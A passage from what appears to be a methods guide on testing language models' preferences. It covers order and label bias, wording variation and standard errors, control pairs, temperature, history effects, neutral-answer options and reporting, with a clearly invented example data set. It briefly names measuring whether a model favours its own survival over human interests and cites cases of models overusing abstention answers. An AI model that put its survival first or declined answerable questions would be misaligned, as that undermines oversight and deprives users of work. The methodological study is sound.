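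In Temkit's data, the effect of history seems to be concentrated, as expected, in items on which a model's answers were already divided. The average score was −0.135 for the items with the most divided answers without any history, and −0.041 for items on which all ten answers agreed. The size of the change also had a rank correlation of 0.47 with how divided the answers were, but part of that correlation comes from sampling noise. If a model says "yes" half the time and the history has no effect, two sets of ten calls will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average, while an item that the model always answers the same way will show no difference.

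The settled items also changed more than a fixed shift in log-odds would predict. Moving an answer from 50% to 63.5% takes a shift of about 0.55. Few items fell just short of full agreement, so 99% is a reasonable guess for where the settled ones started. The same shift against an answer at 99% would lower it only to 98.3%, but the settled items moved by four points. This counts against the idea that history affects only choices that aren't already settled. So does Armstrong's finding that an inserted "Yes" or "No" shifted the log-odds of answers that were already nearly certain.

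The calculation is rough because Temkit's averages combine scores for "yes" with scores for "no". A reanalysis could use the rate of "yes" throughout and analyze the three kinds of history separately. That still wouldn't be enough for the debates and persuasion, because Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which models from different companies disagreed, and a change of answer doesn't show how close the first choice was.

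## How to randomise, repeat and interpret preference tests

A researcher can learn little from a changed answer unless she also knows how close the choice was beforehand. She has to plan for this before she first queries the model, because no later analysis can separate two causes that always varied together.

### Fresh conversations and histories

Before writing any prompts, the researcher has to decide whether to measure what the model chooses in a fresh conversation or what it chooses after a certain kind of history. Fresh conversations suit a company that sends each pair of job applications in a separate request. Someone who wants to know what an assistant will choose after an hour of work with a user needs to measure its choices after that kind of history. Buchanan and Foster put every question in its own session, so they tested only choices in fresh conversations.

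If both matter, she should run two arms and report them separately. Pooled results would reflect a mix of conversations whose proportions depend only on how many calls she made in each arm.

In the history arm, the researcher should ask the questions in a new random order in each conversation, because a fixed order would make it impossible to separate the effect of a question's content from the effect of its position. The researcher should also save the full sequence, including the model's replies. With ten questions, each one comes first in about a tenth of the conversations. Those first answers have no history, so they should match the answers in the fresh arm, and a mismatch would point to a mistake in the setup.

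Forty conversations of ten questions each produce 400 answers, but answers in the same conversation may influence one another. Researchers should therefore calculate the margin of error from the variation among the 40 conversations. Randomising the question order shows only whether the earlier conversation matters on average. To measure the effect of a particular earlier answer, researchers have to insert each possible answer in turn, as Kang and Armstrong did.

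### Crossing order, labels and wordings

Swapping the parrot and the kayak between "Option A" and "Option B" changes both their place in the list and their letter. Separating the two effects takes four arrangements, with the parrot listed first or second and labelled "A" or "B". Let d be the log-odds of choosing the parrot without either bias, b the bias towards the option listed first, and a the bias towards the letter "A". In this example, d = 0.5, b = 1.5 and a = 1.

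| Arrangement | Log-odds of choosing the parrot | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parrot at the top, labelled A | d + b + a | 95% |
| Parrot at the top, labelled B | d + b − a | 73% |
| Parrot at the bottom, labelled A | d − b + a | 50% |
| Parrot at the bottom, labelled B | d − b − a | 12% |

The average of the four log-odds is d. Half the difference between the top and bottom averages is b, and half the difference between the "A" and "B" averages is a. Using only the first and last rows would still give the right d, but the effects of list position and letter would appear as one combined effect of 2.5, and a researcher could not separate them.

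A list that starts with "B" looks odd, which could itself affect the answer. Random letters or numbers avoid that. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used random tokens as labels, though only on their portfolio questions. The labels should change from call to call. Chawla and colleagues drew them once per pair, so a preference for one letter could be mistaken for a preference for one option.

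Every order of the options should appear with every wording of the question. If one option always came first under "Which would you prefer?" and second under "Which would you rather have?", an order effect would look like a wording effect.

The wordings also have to be versions of the same question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants to keep the task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring fixed. "Which would you rather have?" is probably an acceptable variant, but "Which would be better for you?" probably isn't, because someone can want the option that is worse for them.

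### Why more calls cannot replace more wordings

A hundred calls with one prompt measure the choice rate for that prompt very well. They contain no information about how the rate would change under another wording. Suppose the researcher uses W wordings with R calls each, the true choice rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ<sub>w</sub>, and the average rate is p. The standard error of her average is then about

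$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{p(1-p)}{WR}}$$

The first term comes from the choice of wordings and the second from random sampling. More calls per wording shrink only the second.

With 200 calls, σ<sub>w</sub> = 0.15 and a choice rate near one half, four wordings of 50 calls give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0225}{4}+\frac{0.25}{200}} = \sqrt{0.005625+0.00125} \approx 0.083$$

The same 200 calls give quite different precision when she divides them differently:

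| Wordings | Calls per wording | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.049 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.037 |

Treating the calls as 200 independent draws would give a standard error of 0.035 in every row. With four wordings, the standard error would still be 0.075 even with an unlimited number of calls.

The difference between four wordings and 20 is larger still in a confidence interval, because the researcher has to estimate the variation between wordings from the ones she used, and four give a poor estimate. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by 3.18 for four wordings and 2.09 for 20, so the 95% intervals extend about 26 and 10 percentage points either side of the average.

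The design in the last row has the smallest error but is rarely a good choice. Few questions have 200 paraphrases that all mean the same thing, and one call per wording can't show whether two answers differ because of the wording or by chance. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how small changes to prompts affect test scores, has this limitation and treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that single samples can make prompts look more influential than they are. Making at least two calls for each combination of wording and arrangement avoids this problem.

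A small pilot can provide an estimate of σ<sub>w</sub>. Suppose ten wordings with 20 calls each give choice rates with a standard deviation of 0.19, which is a variance of 0.036. Sampling alone would produce a variance of about 0.25/20, or 0.0125. The remaining 0.024 comes from differences between the wordings, so σ<sub>w</sub> is about 0.15.

The pilot is worth running because wording sometimes matters very little. When Messing used models to judge whether replies were safe, the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, and the choice of judge for 44%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7%. Preferences may be more sensitive, since presenting the same numbers as a compact list changed Ministral's majority choice between two portfolios, but the researcher should measure this rather than assume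 it.

For a claim about many pairs, such as how often a model favours its own survival over human interests, the pairs are a further source of variation. A simplified version of Messing's formula for N pairs is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{pair}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_{pair,w}^2}{NW}+\frac{\sigma_{call}^2}{NWR}$$

The third term covers wordings that affect some pairs more than others. If all pairs share the same few wordings, the second term stays the same however many pairs she adds, so an interval that leaves it out becomes more misleading as the number of pairs grows. In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was roughly two to three times as large as a reader would have thought.

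### Identical options and clearly worse ones

Every test should include two controls. In the first, both options are the same, so any tendency to pick one must come from its position or label. In the second, one option is clearly worse, such as a parrot that comes with a vet's bill against the same parrot without one. If a model doesn't reliably pick the better option, its choices may not depend on the content of the options at all.

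Buchanan and Foster paired each of 170 portfolios with itself, and nine of the twelve models gave one position more than 95% of the probability on average. When one portfolio was clearly better, all twelve models always favoured it after correction for position. A model can therefore strongly favour one position when the options are identical and still respond to their content when they differ.

The position effect between identical options is also a poor estimate of the effect between different ones. For Ministral 3 8B, the published index implies an effect of at least 3 in log-odds between identical portfolios, while the average effect between different portfolios was 0.38. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures are about 5 and 0.30. This would fit models using position mainly to break exact ties. Whatever the cause, subtracting 3 from the log-odds of Ministral's other choices would be a serious overcorrection.

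Including a clearly worse option also helps check what a model is responding to. Consistent answers show that it responds to something about the options, but that may not be what the researcher has in mind. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had seven models pick a description from a fixed menu as a clue to a hidden pair of objects. Under each of three scoring rules, every model's choices depended reliably on the objects, but in 8 of the 21 combinations of model and rule, the choices were indistinguishable from random ones on the measure the task was built for. A researcher can calculate which clue would be a good choice, but not whether a model should choose a parrot or a kayak, so pairs with an obvious answer are the nearest substitute. She should include some pairs with small differences, and give the worse option the longer description half of the time, in case the model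 just likes long descriptions.

### Temperature, saturation and reasoning

Temperature 1 is the natural setting because it samples from the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0, the model picks its preferred option every time, whether that option's probability is 51% or 99%. Messing points out that this hides the uncertainty without removing it. Yin and colleagues used temperature 1 for this reason, to reveal preferences that position had hidden.

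Researchers should never average results from different temperatures. If the model answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles every log-odds, so a preference of 0.9 and a position pull of 1.3 become 1.8 and 2.6. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced a standard deviation of up to nine points in accuracy scores at temperature zero. Kang found that one software setup distorted samples when it processed many prompts in a batch, repeated the affected checks one prompt at a time, and reached the same conclusions.

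The experimenter should then check for saturation. Kang's 99% rule is a reasonable default for an open-weight model. With sampled answers, 100 calls without an exception are still compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 3%, so they give a lower bound on the size of the log-odds but no upper bound.

Testers also need to check the probability that the model gives neither letter. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens in the portfolio test, while Kang required less than 1%. If the model refused to answer in half of the calls, a 70% rate for the parrot describes only the other half.

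Reasoning on and reasoning off should be separate conditions. Reasoning may change both the model's preference and its bias towards an option's position, so an average over the two conditions would be hard to interpret. If only one condition can be tested, it should be the one people will use. With reasoning on, each call needs a new chain of reasoning, because the scores for "A" and "B" after a single chain would mostly reflect the answer that chain had already reached.

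### Letting the model say "no preference"

A forced choice cannot record a tie, so a researcher may want to add an arm that offers a third answer. Economists have tried this with people, usually attaching a consequence to the third answer.

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from menus of gift cards. Anyone who chose everything on a menu received one of the items at random. Someone who is indifferent loses nothing by choosing everything, but someone with a preference risks getting an item they like less. People chose both items on 16% of the two-item menus.

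An undecided person might also choose both. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) showed that choices can in principle distinguish indifference from indecision. If a person ranks two options exactly equally, replacing one with the other doesn't change the result of a comparison with any third option, but the result may change if the person hasn't ranked the two against each other.

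Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used a similar idea in an experiment that let people postpone a choice at a small cost. As Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, each person considered a lottery and a sum of money. She could commit now to a slightly improved version of either one, or keep the original two and choose between them a week later. Someone who is indifferent should take an improvement, since she would be happy with either option and the bonus is free. Someone who would rather wait is giving up money to avoid deciding. The bonus is essential because it distinguishes a strict wish to postpone from indifference, as Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete.

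That conclusion follows only if people wait because they can't rank the options. They might also expect to learn something, or like keeping their options open. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. In their experiments people chose between headsets, and some could pay up to £1 to defer. Of those who had to choose every time, 57% were perfectly consistent, compared with 71% of those who could defer. But in one of the experiments, the researchers excluded 58 people who had deferred at least once when the menu had only one headset, with nothing to compare.

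Answering "no preference" has no downside for a language model, which makes the answer harder to interpret. When the model has to do the task it picks, a researcher could add a downside by letting it either choose now and do a slightly shorter version of the task, or wait one turn and choose between the full versions. This only works for tasks that the model prefers to be shorter, and the model could still wait because it was trained to be cautious.

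The evidence on whether models overuse neutral answers is mixed. *Mind the Gap* had 24 models compare abstract values and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers ranked the values using only the remaining answers, then compared that ranking with forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Removing weak comparisons can therefore reveal a clearer ranking, unless too few comparisons remain to rank the values.

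In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), by contrast, most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when sources contradicted each other, and 11 of 13 ranked the sources exactly as they had in a forced choice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that a neutral option rarely moved the remaining preferences by more than five percentage points, and that a high rate of neutral answers did not mean that a model was unbiased.

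Where a correct answer exists, models can choose an abstention option too rarely or too often. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. None of the models picked it when a solution existed. When no solution existed, GPT-5.2 picked it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it 3% of the time. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) reports the opposite failure in small models. After one kind of further training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered "Cannot be determined" to 86.5% of science questions, up from 7.1% before the training, although all the questions had an answer.

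The controls can show which way a model errs. "No preference" is the right answer when the options are two identical kayaks, but the wrong one when they are the same parrot with and without a vet's bill. If the model gives that answer equally often in both cases, the researcher can't learn anything from it when the choice is between the parrot and the kayak.

The third answer also needs to appear in every position, which means using six orders. Any general instruction to pick exactly one option has to be removed, as in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), where a neutral system message lets the forced and open versions differ only in the task line and the menu. The forced-choice arm should be kept, since adding an answer can change the odds of choosing one original answer over the other.

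The researcher should report the share of neutral answers separately. Suppose a model answers "no preference" 90 times, "parrot" 8 times and "kayak" twice. Dropping the neutral answers gives the parrot 80%, and counting each as half a vote gives it 53%. A reader couldn't tell from either number alone that the model mostly declined to choose.

### When averaging or a position term is enough

Averaging the choice rates over both orders is usually enough to show which of two options the model favours, and the position term is needed only to measure how strong that preference is. For a single pair, the two methods always give the same result about which option is favoured, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct.

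Both methods can show a preference that doesn't exist if the pull towards the first option depends on which option comes first. Suppose the model has no preference, but the pull is 2 when the parrot comes first and 1 when the kayak does. The log-odds of choosing the parrot are 2 and −1, and half their sum is 0.5, which looks like a 62% preference for the parrot. A real preference of 0.5 with a constant pull of 1.5 would give the same two rates, so the rates from one pair can't separate the two cases. Unequal pulls are plausible, because Yin and colleagues found that position effects changed with the quality of the options. Pairing each option with itself would give some warning, though the pull may be different when the options differ.

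Both methods also fail under saturation, unless the researcher can read an open-weight model's scores. Even then, the researcher can't tell from a corrected value of zero whether the model has a tie or a gap.

Yin and colleagues also warn that averaging or randomising the order doesn't reliably correct the distortion. The problem is clearest when someone relies on a single answer, because a random order doesn't help a job applicant whose file happened to come second. Averaging helps a researcher describe the model, but it helps a user only if the user's software also asks in both orders and has a rule for conflicting answers.

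### From results to conclusions

In the table, "corrected" means the log-odds after removing the effects of position and label. The conclusions apply only if the model passes the control test in which one option is clearly worse.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| The same option wins in both orders and under nearly all wordings | Stable choice in this format |
| The winner changes with the order, but the corrected log-odds clearly favour one option | Position pull over a preference |
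| The corrected log-odds are near zero, and a small improvement to either option decides the choice | Indifference, or a preference smaller than the improvement |
| The corrected log-odds stay near zero after a small improvement to either option, although the model clearly prefers the improved version to the original | Possible gap |
| The corrected log-odds differ between histories that add no new reason | Dependence on history |
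| Nearly every answer takes the same position, the winner changes with the wording, or the intervals are too wide | Undetermined |

One pair can fit several rows. A choice may be stable in fresh conversations and still depend on history.

### An invented data set

Suppose a researcher tests a model with 20 wordings and four arrangements, making three calls for each combination. Each line of the table is then based on 240 calls, 120 in each order. Labels have no effect in this example, and x is the first option named in each line.

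| Choice | Chooses x when x is first | Chooses x when x is second | Corrected log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kayak or identical kayak | 82% | 18% | 0 |
| Parrot or parrot with a vet's bill | 100% | 97% | large |
| Parrot or lamp | 99% | 88% | 3.3 |
| Parrot or kayak | 92% | 35% | 0.9 |
| Blue kayak or green kayak | 82% | 18% | 0 |
| Blue kayak with $10 or green kayak | 99% | 90% | 3.4 |
| Rome or mountains | 82% | 18% | 0 |
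| Rome with breakfast or mountains | 83% | 19% | 0.1 |
| Rome with breakfast or Rome | 99% | 95% | 3.8 |
| Dog or tent, fresh conversation | 86% | 23% | 0.3 |
| Dog or tent, after choosing parrot over kayak | 95% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Dog or tent, after choosing kayak over parrot | 65% | 8% | −0.9 |
| Opera or football match | 100% | 0% | unknown |

The first two lines are the controls. The model has a position bias of about 1.5 towards the first option, and the vet's bill affects its choices.

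The model chooses the parrot over the lamp in both orders, which counts as a stable choice if most of the wordings agree. Between the parrot and the kayak, the majority reverses with the order, but the corrected log-odds favour the parrot. Averaged over the two orders, the model chooses the parrot 63% of the time. If that rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval is about 55% to 72%; ignoring that variation would narrow it to 58% to 68%. Both intervals exclude 50%, so the researcher can report a preference for the parrot as well as a position pull. Without the pull, the model would choose the parrot about 71% of the time.

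The choice between the two coloured kayaks and the choice between the two holidays give identical results until the experimenter improves an option. Adding $10 to one kayak decides the choice in its favour. If the same happens with the other kayak, the model is either indifferent between the colours or cares about them less than it cares about $10. Adding breakfast to the Rome holiday hardly affects the choice between Rome and the mountains, even though the model nearly always prefers Rome with breakfast to Rome without it. If adding breakfast to the mountain holiday also makes little difference, there may be a gap in the model's preferences. This is uncertain because sampling error alone could hide a rise of about 0.5 in the log-odds, enough to take an even choice to 63%. The next test would be to improve one holiday in many small steps.

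The dog and the tent show why results from the history arm should be reported separately. The average for the dog is 72.5% after the model has chosen the parrot and 36.5% after it has chosen the kayak. If the two histories are equally common, the overall average is 54.5%, the same as in fresh conversations, so comparing only the averages would suggest that history made no difference. Repeating an earlier option can't explain the difference between the two histories, because both the dog and the tent are new.

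The test doesn't show whether the model prefers the opera or the football match. The model took the first option in all 240 calls, so its log-odds of choosing the opera were probably above 3.7 when the opera came first and below −3.7 when it came second. Subtracting the pull of 1.5 towards the first option, measured with the identical kayaks, would still give a preference of at least 2.2 for the opera in one order and at least 2.2 for the football match in the other. The pull must therefore be much stronger for this pair, and the researcher needs the model's scores or a different format to learn anything about the preference.

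### What to publish

Messing cites a re-analysis in which someone free to pick the model and the prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. The researcher should therefore fix her wordings, exclusions and decision rules before the main run, as Kang did, and publish enough for others to check whether the result depends on them:

- the exact prompts, including the system prompt, every wording and the way the labels changed
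- the model version, dates, temperature, reasoning setting and, for open-weight models, the software and batch size
- the number of times the model chose each option, separately for each order, label arrangement and wording
- the number of refusals, unusable answers and "no preference" answers for each pair
- the results of both controls, and the share of saturated questions
- the full text of every conversation in the history arm, with a note of which replies the researcher inserted
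- the method behind each margin of error, and whether it includes variation between wordings
- any pairs or wordings that she dropped, with the reason

The counts for each order take up little space and are the hardest result to reconstruct later. In the parrot and kayak comparison, the counts for the two orders are 110 out of 120 and 42 out of 120. Readers can use them to calculate the average, the position pull and the corrected preference.
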